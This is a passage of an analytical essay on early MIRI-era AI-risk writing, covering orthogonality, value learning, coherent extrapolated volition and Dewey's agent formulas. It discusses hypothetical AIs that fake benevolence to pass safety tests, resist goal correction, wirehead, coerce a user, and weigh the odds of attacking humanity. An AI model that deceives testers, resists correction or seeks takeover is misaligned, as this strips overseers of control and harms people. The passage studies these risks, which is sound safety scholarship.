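3. Becoming more intelligent will not make them care about people. *(The section leaves this premise unstated. It needs the possibility claim.)*
4. A superintelligent AI could take the resources that people live on.
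5. For a broad range of AI designs, other uses of those resources would serve the AI's goal better than keeping people alive. *(This needs something close to the default claim.)*
6. A broad range of AI designs could therefore cause human extinction.

An AI that values only paperclips would not leave people even the small share of a planet's energy that they need to live. Suppose it can collect 1,000,000 units of energy, each unit makes one paperclip, and keeping everyone alive takes 100 units. Leaving people those units would reduce its output by only 0.01 per cent, but it would still take them because 1,000,000 paperclips is more than 999,900. If its goal made human survival worth even 101 paperclips, it would leave people the energy. The argument therefore applies only to an AI that is almost completely indifferent to people and always has a use for more energy. An AI with a faint concern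 for human survival might keep people alive, though perhaps not in a way they would enjoy.

Yudkowsky and colleagues gave one reason to expect such indifference. If AIs developed under evolutionary pressure, selection would favour those that valued their own reproduction, and these would rather spend resources on reproducing than on people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues similarly that AI systems that do not prioritise gaining power are likely to lose influence to those that do. But developers and customers also select AIs, and tend to keep the ones that help them. Which pressure is stronger will depend on how people build and use AIs.

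An AI could do all this without knowing anything about human values. But Yudkowsky and colleagues add that unsafe AIs "might actively mimic safe benevolence until they became powerful", since people would destroy an AI that revealed its aims. To mimic benevolence, an AI has to know what benevolence looks like.

Some invented numbers show how much harm this knowledge could do. Suppose that half of all new AIs care about people, and that testers put each AI in ten situations where it could gain by hurting someone. The caring AIs always behave well. An indifferent AI that does not realise it is being tested behaves well half the time, so it passes all ten tests about once in a thousand tries. If an AI passes, the testers can be about 99.9 per cent sure that it cares. But if the indifferent AIs understand what the testers want, they will pass every time too, and the testers will still be only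 50 per cent sure that an AI that passes cares.

### Gandhi's pill and the conscience module

The story of Gandhi and the pill, which appears later in the overview and again in Yudkowsky's 2011 paper, gives the unstated third premise some support. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him a killer, and a murderer would likewise refuse one that made him gentle. In the same way, an AI that understood human values perfectly would use its existing goals to decide whether to adopt them.

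Yudkowsky and colleagues concluded from this that the problem of Friendly AI was to find, among all the minds that people could build, "an AI that prefers to be Friendly", rather than to create "an extra conscience module that constrains the AI despite its preferences". A module that vetoed killing would be a rule outside the AI's goals, like the factory AI's rule against seizing steel. When the AI rewrote its own code, it would have no reason to copy the module into the new version unless someone was checking. An AI that preferred not to kill would copy that preference of its own accord.

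This is a good argument against relying on a conscience module in a machine that can redesign itself, but a much weaker one against using the module as an extra safeguard in a machine that can't. Muehlhauser and Helm's later objection to rules outside an AI's goals is limited in the same way.

Gandhi's refusal shows only that an agent will want to keep its goals, and it might fail. The overview says that most utility functions should be stable "provided that the AI can correctly project the result of its own self-modifications". Yudkowsky and colleagues thought that an AI might have to make a million changes to its code, one after another, without a single catastrophe. If each change independently had one chance in a million of damaging the goal, the chance of the goal surviving would be

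(1 − 0.000001)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 0.37.

The risk from each change would have to be about one in a hundred million for a 99 per cent chance of survival. Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped that programmers could achieve this reliability, because code runs on an almost perfectly predictable chip.

In MIRI's web version of *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, most utility functions should be "trivially stable", and Gandhi will "very likely" refuse the pill. The PDF has only "stable" and "likely". The web version is probably older, since it lists sources consulted in January 2010, while the PDF lists one from May 2012. The PDF's milder wording is easier to defend. Omohundro (2008), whose work the overview cites, argued that "almost all systems" would protect their utility functions, but also discussed exceptional systems that would want to change theirs.

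Muehlhauser was more cautious in the FAQ. He expected an AI to want to keep its original goals, but wrote that it is "hard to predict how goals will change in a self-modifying agent", and that no mathematical decision theory of the time could handle such an agent's decisions.

### The FAQ and the space of possible minds

The FAQ covers much more than the overview, including brain implants and experts' forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive. Its central argument has these steps.

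1. A machine that was better than people at designing AI could improve itself until it was vastly more intelligent than any human.
2. Great intelligence would give it great power.
3. Unless it was a copy of a human brain, there is no reason to expect it to have motivations like ours. *(This needs the possibility claim, and Muehlhauser also uses it to support the default claim.)*
4. Whatever its goals, it would tend to take resources on which human life depends.
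5. Constraints would probably not hold it, and nobody yet knows how to write down or teach a goal that covers what people value. *(This needs the specification claim.)*
6. A superintelligence would therefore be dangerous unless its designers managed to give it the right motivations.

Muehlhauser expected readers to object to the second step by saying that intelligence is no match for a gun or a lot of money. He replied that intelligence had produced both.

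In the third step he moves from the possibility claim to the default claim. Human minds are "a tiny dot in the vast space of all possible mind designs", he wrote, so a superintelligence would not stop because of some concern for humans that is "built in" to every possible mind. The size of that space supports this first claim. In the next sentence he made the default claim, that the machine would pursue its own goal and "give no thought to" concerns that seem natural to humans. The size of the space supports this claim no better than Fox's count of arrangements of atoms did, because engineers do not pick minds at random.

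Muehlhauser made an exception for copies of human brains, which he accepted might have human motives. The way people make a machine therefore affects how likely it is to care about them. A neural network that learns from a vast amount of human writing is neither a copied brain nor a random mind, and the picture of the dot doesn't show which of the two it would resemble more.

"Give no thought to" is also the wrong phrase for a machine that Muehlhauser thought might fake benevolence while it was weak, because faking it would take a great deal of thought about human concerns. His definition of literalness is more careful than the one in his chapter with Helm. He wrote that a superintelligence will "act only on" precise specifications, where the chapter has "recognizes only", so he did not deny that it could understand more.

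To support the specification claim, Muehlhauser compared a list of forbidden actions to a cake recipe that reads "Don't use avocados. Don't use a toaster." Adding more prohibitions would not produce a cake. He also thought that a machine trained on present-day moral cases might make bad decisions after a superintelligence had radically changed the world.

In a later answer, Muehlhauser supported the default claim without relying on the difficulty of defining human values. He wrote that many AI designs, such as neural networks and reinforcement learning, have no "slot" where anyone could put a goal. Such an AI would "end up with some goal" as it improved itself, but its makers might find it very hard to predict which. Even a perfect definition of friendliness would not help them if they had no way to make it the AI's goal. He called this "perhaps the primary difficulty" in designing Friendly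 AI. It is a better reason for worry than the tiny dot, because it concerns methods that engineers use. But an unpredictable goal might include some concern for people.

### The 2012 chapter

Muehlhauser and Salamon gave more space than the FAQ did to evidence about when human-level AI might arrive and what advantages it would have, such as the ability to copy itself. Their argument can be set out in seven steps.

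1. There is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100.
2. If they do, there is a good chance that an intelligence explosion will produce vastly superhuman AI.
3. Almost any such AI would try to preserve itself, keep its final goals, become more intelligent and acquire resources.
4. More intelligence would make it better at achieving its final goals and would not make it want different ones. *(This needs the possibility claim.)*
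5. People would be too weak to negotiate with it.
6. Specifying what people value may be extraordinarily difficult, and teaching an AI good goals by reward and punishment may be no easier. *(This is the specification claim.)*
7. Unless people first learn to build an AI with a stable and desirable goal, self-improving AI may therefore be harmful by default. *(This is the default claim, with a "may".)*

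The third step is the instrumental convergence thesis, which they took from Omohundro and Bostrom. They cited Bostrom again for the fourth step, which separates intelligence from motivation.

They said much less about understanding. They expected superintelligent machines to surpass people in social aptitude, which would require a good grasp of what people want, but they did not describe a machine that understands human values and ignores them. In their account, an AI destroys what people value incidentally, unless someone has specifically programmed it to preserve those things. This could happen whether or not the AI knew what it was destroying. The claim that an AI could know human values without caring about them is still needed to rule out an outcome in which the AI learns what people value and changes its mind.

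Muehlhauser and Salamon's overview illustrates the danger with a version of Yudkowsky's remark that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but that you are made of atoms it can use for something else. The line, which also appears in the FAQ, comes from a book chapter Yudkowsky published in 2008, so it had already been through academic editing. The FAQ keeps more from the blog than the overview. It includes the story of the tanks and the prediction from *Value is Fragile* that a future without detailed inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". The overview includes Gandhi and Deep Blue, but neither document mentions paperclips or the ghost in the machine, and both use "intelligence explosion" instead of "FOOM".

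Readers commented on an early version of the paper in Muehlhauser's *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*. One complained that the section on basic AI drives seemed to build "a lot of speculation on little evidence". Another accepted the gap and suggested that people arrange the world so that working against human values would defeat the AI's own purposes. The AI would not have to share those values, "just understand them".

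### An indifferent AI that might lose

Shulman had made a similar suggestion in his 2010 manuscript on Omohundro's drives, which compares what an AI can expect from cooperation and from conflict. He applied the comparison to AIs that might be able to overpower humanity but could not be confident of succeeding. A weaker AI is less likely to start a conflict because it is less likely to win.

The two effects multiply. Let *s* be the chance that an attack would succeed. Give success a value of 1, failure 0 and cooperation *c*, so that an AI attacks only if *s* > *c*. Suppose that indifferent AIs differ in how well cooperation suits them, with *c* equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Then a fraction *s* of them will attack, and a fraction *s* of those attacks will succeed, so the chance that a given AI overthrows humanity is

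*s* × *s* = *s*².

| Chance that an attack would succeed | Takeover risk if every AI attacks | Takeover risk if AIs weigh up their chances |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |

These AIs care equally little about people, so the gap alone is not enough to predict a conflict. The overview's argument depends just as much on its fourth premise, that the AI is powerful enough to take what it wants.

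Rival AIs could change the calculation. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, pointed out that an AI might act early with a slim chance of success if it expected its chances to get even worse. For example, if cooperation is normally worth 0.6 to an AI, but there is a 90 per cent chance that another AI will seize power first and leave it nothing, cooperation is worth only 0.06, and an attack with a 10 per cent chance of success is the better choice. In one such scenario, which Sotala called "the wars of the desperate AIs", the AIs do catastrophic damage before people contain them. The table leaves out this harm because it counts only successful takeovers.

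More recent writers disagree about how the comparison usually comes out. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) considered the objection that trying to disempower humanity has expected drawbacks for an AI as well as benefits. They doubted that the drawbacks would generally be decisive, because enormous power serves many open-ended goals better than moderate power does. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) presents a model in which misaligned agents generally have an incentive to confront humans to avoid being shut down. The result draws on a theorem about goals sampled uniformly at random, so applying it to goals that engineers have shaped has the same weakness as Muehlhauser's tiny dot.

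*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) defends the opposite conclusion, even for an AI that is acquisitive, misaligned and stronger than people. If such an AI steals everything, people flee and its future income falls. If they cannot flee, they can threaten to produce only enough to live on, so the AI does better to take some of what they make and leave the rest. This gives the AI a reason for restraint as long as it wants what people produce. That reason disappears if machines can produce the same things more cheaply, or if the AI would rather have the land.

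### Time to correct the machine

People have a chance to correct an indifferent AI of uncertain strength, and the speed of an intelligence explosion determines how long they have. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that each improvement makes an AI better at finding the next one, but that progress also gets harder because the easiest improvements come first. They expected rapid progress overall. If software was the main obstacle, there might already be enough hardware to run many fast copies of the first capable AI. They also thought humans were probably far from the limit of intelligence, since ours was the first species able to produce a technological civilization and "possibly" the "dumbest" such species.

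Muehlhauser illustrated the speed with the example of a human brain running on a computer a million times faster than normal. He wrote in the FAQ that it could do more thinking in one second than a person does in 31 years. This is wrong by a factor of about a thousand, since a million seconds is less than 12 days and 31 years is about a billion seconds. At a million times normal speed, such a mind would still do more than 2,700 years of thinking in a day.

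Suppose that people can first recognise an AI's goal as a bad one when it has a certain level of capability, and that it can resist correction once it is *K* times more capable. If its capability doubles every *d* weeks, people have

*d* × log₂ *K*

weeks in which to correct it. When *K* is 1,000, this is about ten doublings. If each takes a year, people have ten years to study the AI, retrain it or switch it off. If each takes a week, they have ten weeks, and nothing the AI learns about their wishes in that time will make it wait for them.

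A long delay helps only if people use it to find out what the AI wants. Shulman's comparison suggests that an indifferent AI will often cooperate while it is unsure of winning, and the overview warns that it may pretend to be benevolent. It could therefore behave very well throughout the ten years. People would need other evidence of its goals, such as evidence from its internal workings, and a slower explosion would give them more time to learn how to get it.

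A reader of the 2012 draft objected to a sentence implying that people get only one attempt at making AI safe. The reader wrote that people had already failed "a million times" but must not fail terminally even once. Mistakes in weak machines are often easy to see and correct, so the danger is a mistake that stays hidden until the AI is strong enough to stop anyone from correcting it.

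## How did the papers propose to make an AI care about what it learns?

An AI with a fixed goal uses whatever it learns about people to pursue that goal. Some of the Institute's writers hoped to make an AI care about human values by giving it the goal of satisfying the values it found people to have, an approach now known as value learning. In the 2010 overview, Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested an AI that would learn human values by watching people, asking them questions and scanning their brains. It would not rely on "a fixed set of imperatives that sounded like good ideas at the time".

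For an AI to care about human values, what it learns about them must determine what it pursues. Learning alone is not enough, since a swindler also watches the widow he courts and asks her questions. *Superintelligence 21*, a guide for an online reading group, compares an AI that pursues what it learns people value to someone who wants to help a friend but doesn't know what she needs. The desire to help comes before any knowledge of her needs, and designers would have to build something equivalent into the AI.

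Yudkowsky and colleagues also wanted to allow for moral progress. They wrote that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery, but that most random changes to its values would make it even worse. They suggested telling the AI to do what people would have told it to do if they had known everything it knew and could consider as many moral arguments as it could. They linked this to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for the state people reach when they adjust their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two agree.

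### Fred and the diamond

Yudkowsky had already described such a goal in detail in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The essay begins with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. It is in box B, but Fred guesses wrong and asks for box A. Someone who knows where the diamond is and gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky called Fred's choice of box A his "decision", and used "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts. Extrapolating a volition means working out what someone would want under better conditions.

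Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should start by acting on the coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) of humankind. This is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we want to be, and had matured together. Knowing more is enough to get Fred his diamond, but other cases need the other conditions. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. If Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified at himself once his hatred faded, the murder is not part of his volition.

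The extrapolation might not give a clear answer. Yudkowsky used "spread" for unpredictability and "muddle" for self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if he had one but would complain if he didn't. He used "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. The greater the distance, the more reluctant the AI should be to act, though it should still listen to warnings. If people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

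The AI would act where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agreed. A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings.

Yudkowsky saw that people could abuse this idea. A politician might claim to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested. Yudkowsky thought people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because they do it badly and are too fond of running other people's lives. An AI need not be fond of running people's lives, but it might extrapolate just as badly. He therefore wanted a young AI to call a programmer or shut down when the extrapolation became too chaotic. If people's extrapolated volition was that nobody should act on it, the AI would replace itself with something else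 or shut down. These safeguards would work only if the AI noticed the problem, and an AI that was confident in a wrong extrapolation might wrongly conclude that everyone would be very happy with the result.

CEV was a response to the specification claim, since programmers would not have to list human values. They would still have to write the procedure that extrapolates them, and Yudkowsky insisted that this procedure be "well-defined in an engineering sense". A procedure does not extrapolate volition just because someone says it does, and he joked that someone could say so of a process that imagined Fred replaced by a potted plant and decoded the waving of its leaves. He also thought choosing a good goal was easier than designing an AI that could be given a chosen goal without wiping out humanity. Arbital describes CEV as too complicated for the first advanced AI and suggests it as a possible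 target for the second.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics* (Tarleton 2010) presented coherent extrapolated volition as an alternative to programming a machine with any particular moral theory. Designers would build a system to discover what goals people would, on reflection, want such machines to have. The approach is "meta-level" because designers choose the method for finding moral answers rather than the answers themselves. Tarleton compared it with other ways of making artificial moral agents and described the parts that were still underspecified.

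### Wanting to want

Muehlhauser and Helm recommended what philosophers call ideal-preference theories, the family that includes CEV. According to these theories, what is good for people is what they would want under better conditions, such as full information. Muehlhauser and Helm began with people's desires about their own desires. In their examples, Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't, and Anthony, a sociopath, reads about the psychology of altruism and wishes he wanted to help people. A machine that satisfied only present desires would give Mary the cake and leave Anthony as he is.

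They thought that extrapolation might remove contradictions among a person's desires and bring different people's desires closer together. In one of their examples, Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah, and both then learn that neither exists. The outcome depends heavily on the machine's beliefs. If it had told them that one of these gods existed, their desires might have converged on worshipping that god.

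Muehlhauser and Helm also hoped that extrapolated values would be simpler than present ones, because people might drop accidental desires such as a craving for ice cream. But reflection can also make values more complicated. A small child may think all lying is wrong, while a thoughtful adult may make exceptions for surprise parties and for hiding refugees from soldiers. The proposal can work even if extrapolated values are complicated, because designers would specify only the extrapolation procedure. A precisely written procedure might also satisfy Muehlhauser and Helm's demand for explicit goal designs.

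The procedure does not guarantee that people will become kinder. Anthony wishes he cared about others, but another sociopath might reflect carefully and wish he had even fewer scruples. If an AI acted for everyone, other people's wishes might outweigh his, depending on whose values the designers included and how they combined them.

Muehlhauser and Helm listed whose values to use among the unsolved problems. They also asked which procedure to choose, how far people's values would converge, and whether a computer could run the extrapolation without doing unacceptable harm. They thought Yudkowsky's condition about people growing up together was especially open to challenge. One objection is that people who grow up together can also make one another crueller.

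People's choices are often inconsistent. In 2004, Nielsen and Jensen published algorithms that inferred a person's utility function by treating the inconsistencies as random errors. As a first step, Muehlhauser and Helm suggested using neuroscience to predict the errors. For example, a man who sets off for the beach on his day off may find himself driving to the office because the habit-forming "model-free" process in his brain has overridden the "model-based" one that plans. Muehlhauser and Helm thought the planning process might contain something like a hidden utility function, which people would endorse if they understood their own brains better.

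Muehlhauser and Helm's proposal to discount habit in favor of planning works well for the man in the car, but planning is not always the better guide to what someone would endorse. The swindler uses a detailed model of the widow to plan his courtship. If he is ever kind to her out of habit, their proposal would give that kindness less weight.

### Ethics as a subject for engineers

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter for a Cambridge handbook, Bostrom and Yudkowsky explained why designers would need to build ethical judgment into a general AI. A toaster contains no representation of its purpose, which exists only in its designer's mind, so a cloth placed inside it may catch fire. Designers can make a toaster safe by imagining what people will put in it, but they can't imagine every situation that a general AI will face.

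For such an AI, designers would have to specify good behaviour by its results, as any action X "such that the consequence of X is not harmful to humans". The AI would then have to predict the consequences of its actions and judge whether they were harmful. Bostrom and Yudkowsky concluded that engineers must design the ethical thinking itself. They added that a safety check would have to verify what the AI is trying to do, since nobody could test its behaviour in every situation. An accurate understanding of harm would not be enough to pass this check, because the swindler also understands harm accurately.

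They then asked what would have happened if Archimedes had built a long-lasting AI with the moral code of ancient Greece, which accepted slavery. He could not have improved matters by making a "super" version of Greek ethics or by letting the AI's values change at random. He would have needed an AI that could recognise at least some later moral changes as progress. We are in the same position, since our descendants may be appalled by something we consider normal.

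Bostrom and Yudkowsky compared this problem to chess. The programmers of Deep Blue could not have told it the best moves, but they could describe the question it had to answer. Ethics has no agreed definition of moral progress to match the rules that define a win in chess. Bostrom and Yudkowsky accepted that designers would first have to understand the structure of ethical questions much as they already understand the structure of chess.

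### Three kinds of agent

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) gave value learning a mathematical form. Dewey wrote the paper for the Singularity Institute, and it appeared in the same conference proceedings as Yudkowsky's paper on complex values.

Dewey's agents act in cycles. In cycle *k*, an agent takes an action *y*<sub>*k*</sub> and then receives an observation *x*<sub>*k*</sub>. The last cycle is *m*. In the formulas below, which simplify his notation, *g* is the history of actions and observations so far, and *h* is a complete history up to cycle *m*. *P*(*h* | *g*, *y*<sub>*k*</sub>) is the probability of *h* if the agent has already experienced *g* and now takes *y*<sub>*k*</sub>. Σ<sub>*h*</sub> means the sum over all possible complete histories, and "argmax" means the action with the highest total.

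A reward maximizer receives a number, the reward *r*, with each observation. It chooses

*y*<sub>*k*</sub> = argmax Σ<sub>*h*</sub> (*r*<sub>*k*</sub> + … + *r*<sub>*m*</sub>) × *P*(*h* | *g*, *y*<sub>*k*</sub>).

Suppose an AI of this kind looks after an elderly woman's garden, and she presses a button to reward it when she is pleased. It learns what she likes and plants it, because this earns perhaps one press a day. If it finds it can wire the button to press itself every second, it will do that instead. Dewey pointed out that people who stimulate their own pleasure centres become sated and less active, but an AI like this would not. It would keep acquiring energy and space to ensure that nobody ever interrupted its rewards.

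Dewey concluded that no amount of careful design could make a reinforcement learner work towards human goals "when it is not forced to". This is true of an agent that chooses its actions to maximise expected reward. But rewards can also shape a learner without becoming its goal, as when parents pay a boy to practise the piano and he ends up playing for pleasure.

The second agent has a fixed utility function *U*, which gives a score to each complete history:

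*y*<sub>*k*</sub> = argmax Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *U*(*h*) × *P*(*h* | *g*, *y*<sub>*k*</sub>).

If the designers assumed that the woman wanted vegetables and wrote a *U* that counts beans, this AI will ignore the button. It may notice that she loves her roses and correctly predict that she will cry if they go, but it will still dig them up to make room for beans. Dewey argued that such an agent would not fool itself with false sensor readings either, as long as its designers had written a *U* that accounted for how reliable its sensors were.

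A value learner has a whole pool of possible utility functions and works out from the evidence how probable each one is:

*y*<sub>*k*</sub> = argmax Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *P*₁(*h* | *g*, *y*<sub>*k*</sub>) × Σ<sub>*U*</sub> *U*(*h*) × *P*₂(*U* | *h*).

*P*₁ is the probability of a history, as before. *U* now stands for each utility function in the pool, and *P*₂(*U* | *h*) is the probability that it is the right one, given everything that happens in *h*. The second sum is the average of the scores that the utility functions give to *h*, weighted by each function's probability. As the online post *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent uses the probabilities that would hold if *h* happened. It can therefore take into account what it expects to learn.

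### Beans or roses

Suppose the gardening AI is a value learner with two utility functions in its pool. One is right if the woman wants vegetables and the other if she wants flowers. Some invented scores show how good each action would be.

| Action | Score if she wants vegetables | Score if she wants flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Dig up the roses and plant beans | 10 | 0 |
| Keep the roses | 2 | 8 |

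The AI starts with a probability of 0.6 that she wants vegetables, so

EU(beans) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

EU(roses) = 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4,

and it plans to plant beans. Before it starts digging, it sees her sit beside the roses every evening for a week. Its designers have specified that a woman who wants flowers would do this with a probability of 0.9, and one who wants vegetables with a probability of 0.2. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that she wants vegetables is now

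(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.12 / 0.48 = 0.25.

The expected utilities become

EU(beans) = 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 0 = 2.5

EU(roses) = 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 8 = 6.5,

so the AI keeps the roses. The AI with the fixed utility function could have seen her sitting there too, and it would still have planted beans.

The value learner also has a reason to watch her before it digs. The chance that she will sit by the roses is 48 per cent, and if she does, it will keep them and expect 6.5. If she doesn't, the probability that she wants vegetables rises to about 92 per cent, and it will plant beans and expect about 9.2. On average it expects about 7.9 from watching first, compared with 6 from digging straight away, so it will watch if the delay reduces that average by less than 1.9.

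The agent does not expect the evidence to favour either answer. The average of the two probabilities it might end up with, 0.48 × 0.25 + 0.52 × 0.92, is the 0.6 it started with. Dewey made the general point in a footnote, writing that an agent can't deliberately raise or lower the probability of any utility function through its actions, as long as its probabilities obey the axioms of probability. He therefore did not expect a value learner to look for evidence that its goals were easy.

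### What counts as evidence

The AI kept the roses because its designers had told it that sitting beside them was a sign of wanting flowers. But the woman may sit there only because that part of the garden gets the evening sun. A clever AI might work this out and predict accurately that she would rather have beans. If *P*₂ takes no account of sunshine, the AI will still treat her evenings by the roses as evidence that she wants flowers and keep them. The gap between knowing and caring reappears one level up, because the AI's accurate knowledge of her wishes in *P*₁ affects its goal only in the ways that *P*₂ allows.

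The mathematics shows why the gap can't disappear altogether. The second sum in the value learner's formula gives a single score to each complete history, so it can be written as

*V*(*h*) = Σ<sub>*U*</sub> *U*(*h*) × *P*₂(*U* | *h*).

Replacing *U* with *V* in the second agent's formula gives the value learner's formula. A value learner therefore has a fixed utility function, but that function refers to something the learner has to find out. It has the same reason to keep *V* that Gandhi has to refuse the pill, even if *V* contains its designers' mistakes. If the designers try to correct *P*₂, the learner will have a reason to resist unless *P*₂ already treats their correction as evidence.

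A badly designed *P*₂ could also reward manipulation. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.99 to vegetables whenever the woman says "I want beans". The AI could threaten to turn off her heating unless she says it, and then plant beans for an expected utility of 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, more than the 7.9 it expects from watching her honestly. The AI knows she would say it only out of fear, but neither utility function in its pool includes fear.

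Dewey's footnote rules out this example, because the AI learns nothing about what she wants from words it has forced her to say, and a consistent set of probabilities would reflect that. Designers would have to make *P*₁ and *P*₂ consistent in this way, and even that might not be enough. If the right utility function is whatever she wants next year, the AI could drug her until she really did want only beans, and the probability of vegetables would rise without breaking any axiom.

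The conflict between learning new values and following present ones can give an agent a motive to influence what it learns. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out when some types of agent face this problem and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

Designers also have to choose the pool of utility functions. If the woman really wants a home for hedgehogs, and no function in the pool mentions hedgehogs, no evidence will lead the AI to provide one.

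They must also choose a common scale for the scores. An AI that cared only about flowers would still prefer the same actions if every score for flowers were multiplied by ten. But the value learner's first calculation would change to 33.2 for roses against 6 for beans, so it would keep the roses before seeing any evidence.

Dewey called the design of the probabilities and the pool "crucial and non-trivial", and presented value learning as a direction for future work rather than a full design for a safe AI.

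His proposal weakens one form of the specification claim, because designers can refer to values without writing them down. But the AI would have to infer those values from human behaviour, which is full of mistakes. When Fred asks for box A, for example, *P*₂ must treat his request as evidence that he wants a diamond and has guessed wrongly about where it is. Designers would need a good theory of how people's wishes and beliefs produce their behaviour, and developing one is much the same task as writing Yudkowsky's procedure for extrapolating volition. The default claim is unaffected, since nothing in the proposal suggests that an AI would become a value learner unless its designers made it one.

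### Training on preferences and principles

Companies now train AI models partly on people's judgments of which answers are better and partly on written principles. Like value learning, this approach uses examples and general guidance instead of a complete list of values. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic aims for its model Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a formal framework for how its models should behave. But this training adjusts a neural network's behaviour without giving it an explicit *P*₂ that defines its goal and that it updates as it learns more about people. Developers still decide which judgments and principles to use, and they can't look up the resulting goal in a formula. In a passage Zvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic explains that it prioritises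 safety over Claude's own ethics mainly because its attempt to teach Claude good values might fail.

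## How did the papers connect the gap to the orthogonality thesis?

Value learning would be unnecessary if a sufficiently intelligent machine came to share human values without help. The Institute's writers had argued against this hope one case at a time. Fox and Shulman, for example, examined three ways intelligence might lead to kindness. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) stated the general principle, the orthogonality thesis, which people on both sides of the argument now usually cite.

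### Bostrom's thesis

According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, have more or less any final goal. Bostrom pictured a graph with intelligence and final goals on orthogonal, or perpendicular, axes, where each point represents a possible agent. The most intelligent agents on this graph include some that want to help people and some whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

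He attached a few caveats to the thesis. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a very complicated goal. An agent must also connect its goal to its decision-making process, which takes some processing power. And an intelligent mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He avoided the word "rationality" because some philosophers think that a rational agent must also have sensible goals. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares normally about his future pains and pleasures, except for any that will happen on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday, even though he will mind the agony as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took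 no position on that, because the man could still be excellent at getting what he wants, which is the ability that matters for predicting what a powerful machine will do.

### Hume, Kant and motivation

David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. A man who believes that his neighbour needs help won't help her unless he also wants to, or wants something that helping her would bring. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact about right and wrong without acquiring any motive to do right. His theory therefore counters the objection to the orthogonality thesis that great intelligence would lead to certain beliefs, and those beliefs to good motives.

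Bostrom did not want his thesis to depend on Hume, so he described three ways it could be true even if some beliefs motivate people by themselves. An agent might have desires strong enough to override those beliefs. It might be extremely intelligent but never acquire those beliefs. Or its design might be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to human beliefs or desires, though its makers could still direct it at any goal.

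Only the agent with overriding desires clearly knows what is right and fails to act on it. The agent that never acquires the motivating beliefs lacks some of that knowledge, and it is hard to say what the alien system knows. Bostrom's thesis could therefore be true even if any agent that fully understood morality would have to be motivated by it.

Another defence of the possibility claim is that knowing what people value is knowledge of their psychology. An anthropologist can learn that the people of a village think it wicked to whistle after dark, and predict who will scold her for it, without thinking it wicked herself. Even a philosopher who holds that sincere moral judgments always motivate can accept this, since the anthropologist has made no moral judgment about whistling. A machine could know human values in the same way.

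David Chalmers had discussed the question in 2010, comparing Hume's view with Immanuel Kant's. Kant held that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If he was right, and if more intelligent beings are also more rational, an intelligence explosion would bring a morality explosion too. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain. He pointed out that Kant's kind of rationality might already include morality, in which case a machine could be very intelligent without being very rational in Kant's sense. He also saw a drawback for designers in Kant's view, since a machine that could recognise irrational values might reject the ones they had given it. Chalmers was sure that engineers could build at least limited systems in which goals and reasoning are separate, but he did not think it obvious that every AI would be like that, or that people are.

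In *The Singularity*, Chalmers later replied to 26 commentaries on his article, including one by Shulman and Bostrom. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested relying on law and contracts to keep the peace with machines. Chalmers answered that this too would depend on the machines' values, since much more powerful beings might have little reason to respect human law. He also noticed that another commentator, Murray Shanahan, had imagined superintelligent beings who held Shanahan's own favorite philosophical views. Chalmers joked that by the same reasoning they would certainly be dualists. People who expect a superintelligence to discover the morality they already hold may be making the same mistake.

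### Who borrowed from whom

Bostrom used the Institute's work at several points. To warn readers against expecting human motives in machines, he quoted a 2008 book chapter in which Yudkowsky described old science-fiction magazine covers where a monstrous alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. Yudkowsky wrote that the artist had apparently never asked why a giant insect would find her attractive. Bostrom added that an AI could be less like us than the insect, which at least evolved and so might care about food, injury and its young.

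He cited Shulman's 2010 manuscript when explaining that an agent might change its own goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain. For early work on giving an AI a chosen goal, he referred readers to Dewey's value learners and Yudkowsky's 2011 paper on complex values. His reference list gives Yudkowsky's paper the title of its long version but the page numbers of its short one. He also thanked Muehlhauser for comments and discussion.

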